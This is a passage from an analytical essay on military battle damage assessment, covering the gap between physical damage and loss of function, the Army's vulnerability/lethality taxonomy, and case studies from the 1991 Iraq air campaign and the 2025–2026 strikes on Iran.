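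A confidence level is optional for functional damage, which seems the wrong way round, because judging function usually takes more inference than judging physical damage. Suppose an analyst is 96 per cent sure that a bomb wrecked a generator and 70 per cent sure that the building had no other source of power. If the two judgements are independent, the analyst should be only about 67 per cent sure that the building has lost its power (0.96 × 0.70). A report without a confidence level for function would not show that the physical damage was "confirmed" but the loss of function only "probable".

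When there is no intelligence about the result of a strike, analysts may estimate the damage from the aircrew's report and the weapon's known performance. The Joint Chiefs tell them to label every such estimate "possible". In their example, a weapon with a 75 per cent probability of damage gives "possible severe damage", and one with a 30 per cent probability gives "possible moderate damage".

Calling a 75 per cent chance of damage "possible" is defensible as a way to warn readers that nobody has looked. But it is a mistake to report a lower probability as milder damage, because a 30 per cent chance of wrecking a generator is not the same as moderate damage to it.

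### "Destroyed" as a level of physical damage

The basic physical levels are no damage, damaged, destroyed and unknown. Many types of target also have light, moderate and severe levels, and each type has its own threshold for "destroyed":

| Target element | Physically destroyed when |
|---|---|
| Permanent bridge | One or more spans have dropped |
| Pontoon bridge | Two or more adjacent sections have sunk |
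| Building | 75 to 100 per cent of its area is damaged |
| Bunker | More than a third of the roof or side walls has collapsed |
| Steel tower | It has collapsed or toppled |
| Air vent of a tunnel | A crater or debris completely blocks the opening |

These thresholds measure different quantities. A ten-span bridge counts as destroyed when it loses one span, while a building with a tenth of its area damaged counts as only lightly damaged. The difference makes sense because vehicles cannot cross a bridge with a missing span, whereas people can often work in the undamaged part of a building. The "physical" scale therefore already reflects judgments about function.

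Physical damage and loss of function can hardly be separated for runways. The runway damage scale has no "destroyed" level, and its highest level is "interdicted", which means that no undamaged stretch is long or wide enough for take-off. The length and width needed depend on the aircraft, and the Joint Chiefs consider a fighter base interdicted if its own aircraft cannot operate normally, even if another type could still use the runway.

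The entry for air vents differs most from what "destroy" means in an order. A vent blocked by debris counts as physically destroyed until workers clear it, which they might do in an afternoon. For military units, the highest rating on the scale is "severely attrited", which means more than 30 per cent visible casualties or damage, whereas the U.S. Army's artillery definition calls a 30 per cent loss "destruction".

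A building with a steel or concrete frame can be "destroyed" while its frame still stands, because broken windows and blown-out wall panels count towards the damaged area. The damage percentage also depends on whether it covers the whole building or only part of it. In the Joint Chiefs' example, severe damage to the top three storeys of a ten-storey building is moderate damage to the building as a whole.

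### Where damage and function come apart

"Destroyed" correctly describes the sunken sections of a pontoon bridge. But an enemy with spare sections can soon repair the bridge, so the word is a poor guide to whether vehicles can cross the river next week.

A building can lose its function before it is physically destroyed. General guidance treats a building as unusable, and so functionally destroyed, once it has 50 per cent structural damage. On the physical damage scale, about that much damage is only "severe".

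The 50 per cent figure is a rule of thumb, because a building's function depends on what is inside it and where. An attack may wreck the fragile computers in a headquarters before it does much damage to the walls. Factory machinery is often tougher than the building around it, and a factory with a hole in its roof may still work at full capacity. For an industrial building, the Joint Chiefs regard damage to the floor as a better sign of lost function than damage to the structure.

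The same damage can also matter more to one user than to another. A blocked tunnel entrance is a serious problem for a depot, which has to get its stores out, but much less serious for a command post, which can keep sending orders from inside. A half-ruined office block is useless as an office, but the Joint Chiefs note that it may now be an excellent hiding place for snipers.

Visible damage can also understate the loss. Many weapons used against bridges explode after passing through the deck, so the holes in the deck may be the smaller part of the damage. An analyst looking from above cannot see the underside.

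### Levels of functional damage

Functional damage has its own scale, based mainly on how much of its normal capability the target has lost:

| Functional level | What it means |
|---|---|
| No functional damage | No loss of capability, and little or no damage to critical elements |
| Light | A loss of less than 15 per cent |
| Moderate | A loss of 15 to 45 per cent |
| Severe | A loss of more than 45 per cent |
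| Functionally destroyed | Unusable for its original purpose until someone repairs or replaces critical elements |
| Abandoned | No longer used for its intended purpose, whatever its physical condition |
| Unknown | The force attacked critical elements, but there is too little information to judge the result |

The figures of 15 and 45 per cent also appear on the physical scale for buildings, but a rating on one scale cannot be converted into a rating on the other. A factory with 30 per cent of its area damaged may have lost none of its output, or all of it.

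"Severe" is also very broad. It covers both a power station that still produces half its normal output and one that produces a hundredth of it, although only the first may be able to keep a city's hospitals running. A report that gives the estimated percentage is much more useful than one that gives only the level.

The definitions of "destroy" are a poor fit for a working radar whose crew has fled. Analysts can call it "abandoned" without claiming that anyone has destroyed it.

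### One generator or three

The Joint Chiefs give an example in which the same physical damage has different functional results. An attack aims to cut off a building's power for 24 hours. A bomb hits the building's one generator, which stands outside in the open, and an analyst reports it as "confirmed destroyed" from an image of the crater. The generator was the only source of power, so the building is functionally destroyed for the purpose of this attack.

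Now suppose the analysts know the building also has two backup generators, but not where they are. Nobody has attacked the backups, so the analysts assume they work. The main generator is still "confirmed destroyed" and still functionally destroyed. But the building as a whole has only light functional damage and will probably have power throughout the 24 hours.

A logical formula shows what has changed. Let G mean that the main generator works, A and B that the first and second backups work, and P that the building has power.

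- One generator: P = G
- Three generators: P = G OR A OR B

The bomb makes G false in both cases. In the first, P is then false as well. In the second, the formula reduces to P = A OR B, and the building has power as long as either backup works. To cut the power, all three have to fail:

NOT P = (NOT G) AND (NOT A) AND (NOT B)

The report on the physical damage doesn't show which case applies. To tell, analysts need to have worked out before the attack how the building's parts fit together.

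A small change to the layout can reverse the result. Suppose all three generators feed the building through one switchboard, S:

P = S AND (G OR A OR B)

A fire in the switchboard would black out the building even if all three generators still worked, and an analyst who counted only damaged generators would report no damage.

One limit of the formula is that its inputs may be guesses. If each of two backups has a 90 per cent chance of starting, and the two are independent, there is a 1 per cent chance that both fail to start. But if they share a fuel tank that is empty one time in ten, that chance is at least 10 per cent.

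The formula also treats power as all or nothing. If the building needs 100 kilowatts and its two backups supply 30 each, running on the backups alone leaves it 40 per cent short. That is moderate functional damage, but P would still be true in the formula.

Physical damage alone also doesn't establish how long a loss of function will last. The Joint Chiefs conclude that because the only generator is inoperable, the power must be off for at least 24 hours. That follows only if nobody can repair the generator or bring in another one within a day. A mobile generator brought in by lorry could restore power by the evening.

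### From the hit to the mission

Engineers who study weapon damage faced the same problem in the 1980s, when the U.S. Army began firing at complete armoured vehicles in tests and had to predict the results. The existing computer models used the point where a round hit to calculate a single number, the probability of a kill. The U.S. Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity's *An Integrating Framework for Interdisciplinary Military Analyses* (2017) reports that critics called the predictions for the Bradley fighting vehicle unreliable. *Historical Perspectives on Vulnerability/Lethality Analysis*, a collection of veterans' recollections edited by Klopcic and Reed (1999), also mentions significant differences between the tests and the models.

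Part of the trouble was that engineers could not check a prediction in the form of "0.6" against the particular broken parts they found in a vehicle after a test.

Paul Deitz, an Army analyst, proposed dividing the process into separate steps. Klopcic (1999), in *The Vulnerability/Lethality Taxonomy as a General Analytical Procedure*, traces the idea to Deitz's work in the late 1980s. Michael Starks, who worked with Deitz on it, then joined Klopcic and James Walbert in putting it on a firmer mathematical footing. The result is the *vulnerability/lethality taxonomy*. Vulnerability is how easily a target suffers damage, and lethality is how well a weapon inflicts it. The taxonomy has four main levels:

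1. *The encounter*: which weapon meets which target, and where it hits.
2. *The damaged parts*: a list of which parts still work and which do not.
3. *The remaining capability*: what the target can still do, such as its top speed.
4. *The usefulness of that capability*: what the loss means for the fight.

Analysts use physics to get from the encounter to the damaged parts, and engineering to get from the parts to the capability. Getting from capability to usefulness requires some judgement about what the target has to do. If O₁₂, O₂₃ and O₃₄ stand for these three steps, the whole process is:

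usefulness = O₃₄(O₂₃(O₁₂(encounter)))

The generator formula is a small example of O₂₃. For a tank, engineers use *fault trees*, diagrams that show which combinations of broken parts take away a given capability.

If a target has n parts and each either works or does not, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of working and broken parts. A building with three generators has eight, and it has some power in seven of them. An analyst who knows which generators work can tell whether the lights are on, but seeing the lights on shows only that at least one generator works. Evidence about function therefore cannot replace evidence about damage, even when it answers the commander's immediate question.

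Klopcic stresses that engineers can, at least in principle, measure the first three levels directly. The fourth level may include opinions about what matters. Deitz and others later tried to make the fourth level more definite in the *Missions and Means Framework*, which the U.S. Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity describes. The framework replaces "usefulness" with tasks from official military lists, each with its own conditions and standards. Three more levels describe the time and place of the tasks, the surrounding conditions, and the purpose of the mission.

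The framework is a cycle in which a task leads to an encounter that changes the state of some parts. Analysts then work out the remaining capability and compare it with what the next task requires. Repairs also change the state of the parts, so they enter the cycle in the same way as damage. The later steps don't depend on what caused a part to fail. A radar with a failed processor has the same remaining capability whether a bomb or a power surge caused the failure.

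In a paper that appeared before the framework, Klopcic complained that people who added levels to the taxonomy had often already decided how to do their analysis and were using the levels only to record it. This complaint may also apply to the framework. The framework partly addresses it by using tasks with stated standards, which an analyst can check. But someone still has to choose the tasks, and the U.S. Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity accepts that this is a matter of judgement.

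Battle damage assessment roughly follows the same steps. Phase 1 covers damaged parts, phase 2 covers remaining capability, and assessors compare that capability with the commander's aim to judge whether the force achieved its task. The match is weakest in phase 1, where a finding such as "thirty per cent of the building's area is damaged" does not identify which parts are broken. No formula can convert that figure into a loss of function until someone finds out what was in the damaged area.

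The list of broken parts can also keep growing after the attack, so an accurate report on a burning ship can be wrong an hour later. Robert Barr, a contributor to Klopcic and Reed's collection, recalls that British ship losses in the Falklands, where fire spread from unburnt missile fuel, worried American ship designers. Barr also describes a Navy computer program that traced a weapon's impact through a ship's components and systems to its missions, and that was beginning to account for fire and flooding.

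### Mobility, firepower and catastrophic kills

In this field a "kill" is the loss of a particular capability, and nobody has to die. Three kinds are common for armoured vehicles:

- A *mobility kill* (M-kill) takes away the vehicle's ability to move.
- A *firepower kill* (F-kill) takes away its ability to fire effectively.
- A *catastrophic kill* (K-kill) leaves it beyond repair.

For a tank, the Joint Chiefs associate mobility and firepower kills with damage that the crew cannot repair on the battlefield. On their scale of physical damage, a tank that has suffered either kill is "damaged", and only a catastrophic kill makes it "destroyed". Other equipment has its own categories, such as an aircraft kill that prevents take-off until someone makes repairs.

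The abbreviation "F-kill" can mislead because the Joint Chiefs use it for lost firepower in their definitions for armoured vehicles but expand it as "functional kill" in their glossary. A reader who relied on the glossary might conclude that a tank with a broken gun could do nothing.

A kill category describes a vehicle's capability, but whether the vehicle can complete its mission also depends on what the mission is. A tank that can fire but cannot move can still guard a bridge, though it cannot carry out an order to advance ten kilometres. If its tracks worked and its gun were broken, the same tank could make the advance but would guard the bridge poorly.

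Three categories are still too few for some purposes. *Degraded States Vulnerability Analysis of a Foreign Armored Fighting Vehicle* (Burdeshaw, Abell and colleagues, 1993) used six: mobility, firepower, the ability to find targets, crew, communications and catastrophic loss. Most of these had several levels. A vehicle might be slightly slower, much slower or unable to move, and its gun might be less accurate, slower to fire or unable to fire on the move.

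Burdeshaw and colleagues set out to compare these results with scores from an older method, which covered only mobility, firepower and catastrophic kills. They concluded that the comparison provided no useful information, because the new results described what the vehicle could do and the old scores described how useful it would be in combat. Klopcic explains that the traditional mobility and firepower scores also include weights for how serious a loss is and how likely the crew is to need the missing capability. A mobility score of 0.5 therefore does not mean that the vehicle has lost half its speed or has an even chance of being unable to move.

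### Why one number cannot stand for every level

A figure of 0.5 for an attack on the building with the generators could mean that there is an even chance the whole building has lost power, that half the rooms have certainly lost power, or that the building has lost half its value to the enemy because the rooms without power contain the radios. A commander who needs the radios off the air would respond differently to each.

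Even when everyone agrees on what a single damage number means, it can be miscalculated. Klopcic describes the danger of "averaging too soon". Suppose an attack has an even chance of wrecking all of a building's three generators and an even chance of missing them all. On average, one and a half generators survive. If the building needs only one, an analyst who starts from that average will conclude that the power stays on, but the building actually loses power half the time. The analyst has to work out the result for each possible combination of damage before averaging.

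Combining several hits causes a similar problem. Modellers often use this rule, where P₁, P₂ and so on are the kill probabilities of the separate hits:

P(total) = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…(1 − Pₙ)

Suppose a building has two generators, either of which can supply all its power. One hit is certain to wreck the first generator, and another the second. Neither hit alone would black out the building, so each has a kill probability of zero, and the rule gives a total of zero. But after both hits the building has no power. The U.S. Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity argues that analysts should first add up the damage to the parts, then work out what the target can still do.

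The rule can also overstate the chance of a kill. Suppose two identical bombs will both wreck a bunker if its roof is thin and both fail if it is thick. If the roof is equally likely to be either, each bomb has a 50 per cent chance of success. The rule gives the pair a 75 per cent chance, but the true figure is still 50.

A single probability can be helpful when it names the capability lost and the period, as in "There is a 70 per cent chance that the building will have no power for the next 24 hours." A wargame with thousands of vehicles needs simple inputs, and a commander often needs a simple answer. The U.S. Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity therefore goes too far when it calls kill probabilities "fundamentally useless" for understanding how well a force performs its tasks. But a single probability doesn't show which parts are broken or how long repairs will take, so it cannot replace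 the other levels.

### The cost of being wrong

If analysts wrongly think that a target still works, the force may attack it again needlessly. Another attack uses up weapons, puts aircrews at risk, and may harm civilians nearby.

If analysts wrongly think a target has stopped working, forces may move within its reach. Aircraft may fly past a radar that can still detect them, or soldiers may cross a river in front of a tank that cannot move but can still fire.

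Confusing physical damage with loss of function can lead an analyst to underestimate or overestimate the effect of an attack. An analyst who sees that a headquarters' walls are intact may recommend another attack when all its computers are already wrecked. One who sees a wrecked generator at an air defence site may assure the commander that the site has no power when its backups are running.

The Joint Chiefs let a commander vary the evidence required by target. A commander may, for example, accept estimated damage for infrastructure but insist on better evidence for targets linked to weapons of mass destruction. The Joint Chiefs do not explicitly compare the consequences of error, but the distinction makes sense if wrongly judging such a target to be out of action would be much worse than making the same mistake about a warehouse.

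A simple calculation shows how the costs affect the evidence a commander needs. Let p be the probability that the target still works, R the cost of another attack, and E the cost of leaving a working target alone. If another attack would be lawful and certain to succeed, it is worth making when

p × E > R, or p > R/E

If leaving a working missile site alone would be 50 times as bad as attacking it again, another attack is worthwhile when there is more than a 2 per cent chance that the site still works. Even a "confirmed" assessment may not be enough to justify holding off, since it allows up to 5 per cent doubt. If leaving a working supply depot alone would be only twice as bad as another attack, the threshold is 50 per cent, and a "probable" assessment is enough.

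In this calculation, p has to be the probability that the target still functions. An analyst could be certain that the three-generator building's main generator was wrecked, and p would still be close to 1.

Commanders can also wait for more information, which is often the best choice. If a satellite will pass over the missile site before any aircraft come within range, commanders lose little by waiting for another look, and it may prevent both mistakes. If the aircraft are already on their way, commanders have to decide with the evidence available, which may be a single image from phase 1.

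## Strikes after which damage and function differed

An intact tank whose crew has fled and a bombed power station that still works are hard cases for any definition of "destroy". The 1991 air campaign against Iraq produced many such cases, and auditors and inspectors later checked some of the wartime claims. The June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites produced more, but the checking of claims about those strikes has barely begun.

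### What counted as success in Iraq

From 17 January 1991, American and allied aircraft bombed Iraq for 43 days to drive its army out of Kuwait. *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), an audit for Congress by the General Accounting Office (GAO), used the Defense Intelligence Agency's last wartime report on each of 432 fixed targets. The auditors rated the campaign against a target "fully successful" if the target was destroyed or unusable and the agency advised against another attack. The target could have stopped working because of bombs or merely the threat of them.

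This test is close to the functional reading of "destroy", but it does not require the loss to last. A radar passed because it was not operating, although the agency called it only "50 percent degraded". A bridge passed after a direct hit closed it, although traffic had taken another route. An airfield passed although it could still support limited operations.

The campaign fully succeeded against 229 of the 432 targets, or 53 per cent. But success against single targets was a poor guide to the condition of the target system:

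| Type of target | Fully successful | What happened to the wider system |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | 9 of 24 | Over 90 per cent of refining stopped, but the army had fuel for weeks or months |
| Electricity | 13 of 23 | Generating capacity fell by almost 90 per cent |
| Bridges, railways and other supply lines | 35 of 52 | Most ground forces had adequate supplies until the ground attack |
| Nuclear, biological and chemical sites | 16 of 21 | The nuclear programme was virtually intact |

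The campaign had its highest success rate against nuclear, biological and chemical sites, but it fell far short of its goal there. Aircraft severely or moderately damaged three nuclear facilities, under 15 per cent of those that United Nations inspectors later identified. The reports on the bombed sites may have been accurate, but American planners did not know that most of the others existed.

### Iraqi tanks

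Commanders wanted air attacks to halve Iraq's armour and artillery before the ground attack began, so they needed a running count of tanks. On 29 January General Norman Schwarzkopf, the head of US Central Command, complained that vehicles had to be "on their backs like cockroaches" before his intelligence staff would count a kill. Andrews reports, in a U.S. Air Force study of the attacks on Iraq's Republican Guard, that the Army's commander in the region put the Guard at 99 per cent of full strength on 31 January, and that pilots who flew over one of its divisions, the Tawakalna, at 2,000 feet on 1 February estimated its strength at 50 per cent or less.

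The pilots also found that only about half of the division's revetments, the earth banks that shelter vehicles, held real targets. The rest held plywood decoys, old pickups, farm equipment and barrels of oil. Iraqi troops lit fires beside working vehicles to make the vehicles look as if they had already been hit.

Schwarzkopf's complaint was partly about what "destroyed" means. Analysts who count only tanks that look wrecked from above miss those that look intact but cannot fight. But the pilots' estimate was probably just wrong. After the war, the CIA estimated that the Tawakalna had lost 30 per cent of its tanks by the start of the ground attack, after three more weeks of being attacked.

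The argument had reached Washington before the ground war started. The CIA estimated that bombing had destroyed 10 to 15 per cent of Iraq's tanks and artillery in Kuwait, while the Pentagon's figure was 35 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA’s Iraqi Damage Estimate Is Lower*. Intelligence sources attributed the gap to "different tools and philosophies". As a rule of thumb, the Army, which was in charge of the count, accepted a third of the kills that A-10 pilots claimed, half of those that some crews with laser-guided bombs claimed, and every kill that a photograph or an Army liaison officer confirmed. Such discounts can correct for average exaggeration, but they cannot identify which tanks still work. A House Armed Services Committee report later found that the Army had "no book, no doctrine" for the job, according to the Associated Press' *Report Says Air Attack Successes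 Overstated* (1993).

GAO describes two post-war studies that tried to settle the matter, though they measured different things. In one, Army specialists examined 163 tanks that the Iraqis had left behind. Of these, 78 either had no combat damage or had been blown up by the Iraqis themselves. The other 85 had taken 145 hits, only 28 of them from aircraft. The specialists examined whichever tanks they could find, so these proportions can't be applied to the whole Iraqi army.

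The CIA used aerial photographs to identify tanks in 12 divisions that never moved to where the ground fighting took place. It credited all 1,135 of them, out of 2,665, to air attack, including tanks that had broken down for lack of maintenance and tanks whose crews had left.

The CIA's figure of 43 per cent is therefore too high as an estimate of the tanks that aircraft wrecked. It is a much better estimate of the tanks that took no part in the ground battle, which is what soldiers about to attack most needed to know. Many of these tanks were wrongly labelled "destroyed"; the intact ones fit "abandoned" on the scale of functional damage. A division that stays dug in while the enemy drives past is at least "neutralized".

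Defense.info's *The Fog of War Never Lifts* (2025), an opinion article, defends Central Command and argues that the wartime sceptics were incompetent. It cites a final total of 3,700 destroyed tanks out of 4,280, but that total seems to cover the whole war, so it cannot show how many tanks air attacks had destroyed before the ground attack. The Pentagon later cut its wartime count of destroyed armoured personnel carriers from about 2,400 to 1,450, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Hails Gulf Victory but Admits Lapses*.

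### Iraqi electricity

Nobody disputed that the lights went out in Baghdad. The trouble was how long they stayed out.

Iraq's power stations could generate about 9,500 megawatts before the war. By 20 January the figure was about 2,500, and attacks on smaller plants eventually brought it down to about 1,000. (GAO calls this about 15 per cent of pre-war capability, but it is nearer 11 per cent.)

Planners had wanted to cut the power for only a few days or weeks, so they chose switching equipment and transformers, which engineers can repair fairly easily. Pilots also bombed the generator halls. GAO suggests that the pilots may not have known about the plan. In its report to Congress, the Pentagon blamed faulty instructions and poor damage assessment.

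The Los Angeles Times' *Gossamer Helps Black Out Baghdad* (1991) reports that, according to city officials, the blackout began when a strange gossamer fell from the sky and short-circuited equipment, and that missiles followed. Crews can clear the strands from a shorted line, but a turbine with a hole in it needs repair. The officials expected repairs to take at least three years. An Iraqi engineer in Reuters' *Baghdad May Not Have Full Power for a Year* expected them to take at least one year in the capital.

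Four months after the fighting, Iraq was generating only 20 to 25 per cent of its pre-war electricity, according to a Harvard report summarized in the blog post *The 1991 Gulf War* (2016). The Harvard team thought the war had damaged 17 of Iraq's 20 generating plants and that 11 of those were total losses. The research summary *Health and Welfare in Iraq after the Gulf Crisis 1991* reports that Iraq lacked the spare parts to repair the rest.

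The fraction of function left, f(t), fell to about 0.11 and was still no higher than 0.25 long after the mission had ended. The electrical system is best described as "degraded by almost 90 per cent", in cyberspace doctrine's sense of "degraded". Many of its power stations were destroyed, but the system itself was not, on either the strict or the mission reading, because f(t) never reached zero.

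The loss of power lasted several months longer than the attackers wanted. An order to neutralize the power stations would not have prevented this, because it sets only a minimum time for them to be out of action. The extra months came after the war, when the loss of power had no military use but did a lot of harm, because water and sewage plants need electricity. The Los Angeles Times cites human rights groups' estimate that 70,000 Iraqi civilians died in the six months after the war from hunger and poor medical care that resulted from damage to the country's infrastructure. If the order had also set a date by which it should be possible to restore power, it would have ruled out attacks on the generator halls.

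### Iraqi air defences

By the second week of the war, Iraq's radar-guided missiles were doing almost no damage because crews were firing them without guidance. GAO does not explain why, but the crews were probably keeping their radars off to avoid attack.

The crews still launched about 151 of these missiles in the last eight days of the war, but only two hit or brought down an aircraft. An analyst who counted either launches or wrecked launchers would have wrongly concluded that the batteries were working well. The batteries were suppressed rather than destroyed. They could still fire, but they performed below the level their task required, and presumably would have recovered if the threat had gone away.

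But suppression covered only part of the system. Guns and heat-seeking missiles, which need no radar, stayed dangerous at low altitude, and Iraqi forces shot down 11 aircraft in the last three days. After the second day most aircraft bombed from medium or high altitude to stay out of reach, and pilots told GAO that unguided bombs were much less accurate from those heights. The air defences therefore still gave Iraqi tanks some protection by keeping most aircraft high.

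Iraq's air force lost its function even more completely, although much of it survived. Of 724 aircraft, the coalition destroyed 290, another 121 fled to Iran, and 313 were intact in Iraq at the end of the war. Iraq kept the intact aircraft in shelters and among civilian buildings and hardly used them in combat. The air force was neutralized for the purposes of the war, but GAO judged that enough of it had survived to threaten the region.

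### The 2025 strikes on Iran

On 21 June 2025 the U.S. Air Force dropped a dozen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant deep inside a mountain. President Donald Trump declared the target "completely and totally obliterated", according to American University's *What damage did the US do to Iran's nuclear program* (2025). The United States also struck Natanz and Isfahan, and Israel had been bombing Iranian nuclear sites for more than a week.

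Within days, the Defense Intelligence Agency's first assessment leaked. It drew on Central Command's battle damage assessment. According to CNN's *Early US intel assessment suggests strikes on Iran did not destroy nuclear sites* (2025), one person who knew the contents of the agency's assessment said the strikes had set Iran back "maybe a few months, tops" and described the centrifuges, which enrich uranium, as largely intact. The agency also concluded that Iran had moved much of its highly enriched uranium before the strikes, according to Reader Supported News' *US Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites Only Set Back Program by Months*.

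Other officials gave longer estimates. CIA director John Ratcliffe said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and in early July Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell put the setback at one to two years. The administration told the UN Security Council only that the strikes had "degraded" the sites, according to Al Jazeera's *US didn’t destroy Iran’s nuclear programme*.

Some of this was a factual disagreement about whether the centrifuges under the mountain would still spin, and in June 2025 nobody could go and look. Nextgov's *US strikes didn't fully wipe Iran nuclear program, early intel assessment says* (2025) describes satellite images of burnt buildings and collapsed roofs at Isfahan, but the most important parts of Fordow were underground. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, said that no one had fully assessed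 the damage there but that he expected it to be "very significant".

The first American assessment was also unfinished. According to ABC News (2025), it stated that analysts would need "days to weeks" to collect the data to assess the target system, and that it had not been coordinated with other intelligence agencies. In doctrinal terms, people were quoting an early judgement about damage as if it were a phase 3 assessment of the whole nuclear programme. Defense.info objects, more fairly than it does about tanks, that analysts were using overhead images to judge the effects of blast and pressure, which such images show badly. A centrifuge is delicate and spins extremely fast, so a shock could ruin it inside a hall that looks undamaged.

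People also disagreed without noticing that they were talking about different things. Trump's "obliterated" referred at various times to Fordow, to Iran's enrichment facilities and to its whole nuclear programme. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied the word to Iran's nuclear "ambitions", which are intentions rather than physical targets. A strike could wreck a plant and still leave the stockpile and the ambitions intact.

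*Disruption or Dismantlement*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, examines whether the strikes delayed the programme by months or dismantled it for years. On the mission reading, a plant that stays out of use for a year counts as destroyed if the mission lasts twelve days. But the stated aim was to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, and that aim has no end date. If T, the end of the mission, never arrives, the mission reading becomes the strict one, and no delay is long enough. This is probably why an estimate of "a few months" sounded like failure to many people, though a few months would have been plenty for most military targets.

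### What the next seventeen months added

Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* notes that the United States and Israel again went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck its nuclear sites. Trump has said that a major reason for the war was to deny Iran the ability to develop nuclear weapons, while still insisting that the 2025 strikes had obliterated its programme. That reason is hard to reconcile with the claim that the programme was "obliterated" in any lasting sense.

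The best evidence for the view that the 2025 damage was severe came in October 2026, when Grossi told the Security Council that the IAEA had seen no activity since June 2025 to repair or rebuild any of the damaged facilities, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). The eight months between the two wars were also longer than "a few months".

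The Defense Intelligence Agency may still have been right. It reportedly said that key components *could* restart within months, and Iran may have been able to repair them but chosen not to, because new construction would have attracted more bombing. The estimate of one to two years can't be tested either, because the second war began less than a year after the 2025 strikes, before anyone could see how long the damage would last by itself.

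IAEA inspectors are best placed to assess the damage, but Iran has kept them out of the bombed sites since June 2025. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the agency in November 2026 that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". In Iraq, by contrast, the coalition's victory let inspectors in, and they found most of what the bombing had missed.

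The answer to "was it destroyed?" depends on which part of the programme one asks about:

| Part of the programme | What is known by November 2026 | Word that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The enrichment plants bombed in 2025 | Destroyed or badly damaged, with no sign of repair | Functionally destroyed, probably |
| 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent | Unverified since the strikes | Denied, if Iran cannot reach it |
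| A further enrichment plant at Isfahan | Declared in 2025, never inspected | Unknown |

The uranium matters most because it is enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from the 90 per cent needed for weapons. In June 2026 the IAEA had no information on the stockpile, according to the Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). A month later, according to Sputnik's *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026), Grossi told a Russian state outlet that the agency believed the uranium was still at the nuclear sites. The IAEA can believe this without having verified it, but the belief conflicts with the early American finding that Iran might have moved much of the uranium to secret sites.

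If the uranium is under rubble, it is undamaged but Iran cannot use it for now. Digging it out would probably take weeks if not months, with special machines and protective suits, according to The Jerusalem Post's *How Iran nuclear inspections may change after strikes on key sites*. Material in that condition fits no definition of "destroy", but it fits the Army's older definition of "deny", which is to hinder the enemy's use of something.

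The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the IAEA does not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes Iran's other enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged. Like the building with three generators, the programme can enrich uranium if any one plant works, so accurate damage reports on the others cannot establish that enrichment has stopped.

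### Which definition predicted what happened next

During the fighting, the best guide to a target's usefulness was its loss of function, specified by level, period and task. By that standard, Iraq's radar-guided missiles were suppressed and its air force was neutralized, and a pilot at high altitude could have learned from those descriptions roughly what to expect. Physical damage was a poor guide, because a pilot who relied on it would have feared 313 intact aircraft that almost never came up to fight.

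Once the fighting stopped, physical damage was the more useful measure. Iraq's neighbours had good reason to care about those 313 aircraft. An engineer who knew that bombs had hit the generator halls as well as the switchyards could have predicted a long blackout, but output in January would have fallen about as much if they had hit only the switchyards.

The strict reading of "permanent" was little help at any point. It would classify Iran's bombed plants as "not destroyed" because Iran could rebuild them someday, which gives a government almost no information about the next year or two.

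Damage and function differed in all of these cases, so they cannot show how often physical damage is a good guide to function. It probably is for many targets, such as a bridge that lorries cannot cross because its middle span is gone.

The definitions of "destroy" all describe what has happened to a target, so they don't help until someone has found the target. They would not have helped with Iraq's undiscovered nuclear facilities and do not help now with the plant at Isfahan.

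## Writing "destroy" in orders, databases and formal languages

An officer who receives the order "destroy the radar" can ask what the commander wants, or work it out from the rest of the plan. A computer program can do neither unless somebody has given it the information. For "destroy" to have a definite meaning in software, somebody has to supply five things:

| What the program needs | An answer for the radar | What usually happens instead |
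|---|---|---|
| The function | Detecting aircraft | The order names the radar, and readers infer what it is for |
| The level of loss | No aircraft detected at any range | Readers assume a total loss |
| The period | From 0200 to 0800 | The order gives a time for the attack but not for the effect |
| The enemy's repair capacity | One repair team and no spare processor | Analysts estimate it after the attack, if at all |
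| The objective | Aircraft get past the radar unseen | It is in another part of the plan |

The formula for denial in the 2009 cyber lexicon covers the first three, as scope, level and time, but leaves out repair capacity and the objective. Repair capacity helps determine whether a loss will last, and the objective matters when the force cannot fully meet the other conditions. If the radar starts working again at 0600, a program that has only the period will record a failure, but one that also has the objective can check whether the aircraft had already passed.

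### Orders

The U.S. Army's targeting manual asks for some of this information in quantifiable terms, and refers readers to a legend below its sample attack guidance matrix, the table in which a staff lists its targets and what to do about them. But the legend only explains abbreviations, and the matrix has one-word effects:

| Target in the sample | When to attack | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket launcher | When detected | Neutralize |
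| Air defence missile system | When detected | Destroy |
| Drone control station | 1330 | Neutralize |
| Radar that locates guns | Immediately | Destroy |
| Printing facilities | When detected | Neutralize |

"Neutralize" doesn't specify how long the printing facilities must stay out of use. A few hours without electricity would be enough to stop tonight's leaflets, but the presses may have to stay idle for months if the commander wants no more leaflets until the campaign ends.

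The times don't show how long the effect must last, because they are only for the attack. The drone control station has the most detailed entry, with a clock time and a remark about jamming its communications an hour before the operation starts, but it doesn't indicate when the jamming can stop.

This may do little harm among people who planned the attack together. The Army describes its formats as examples that units can change, and it expects staffs to discuss the matrix in their regular planning meetings. Someone who was at the meeting can read "Neutralize" and remember the longer discussion. But the Army also wants the data from these tables in its command software, "to facilitate digital execution, coordination, and assessments", and the software receives the word without that discussion.

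A fuller entry would not be much longer. For example, "No drones under this station's control from 1330 to 1800" specifies a function, a level and a period, and an assessor can check it.

### The assessment record

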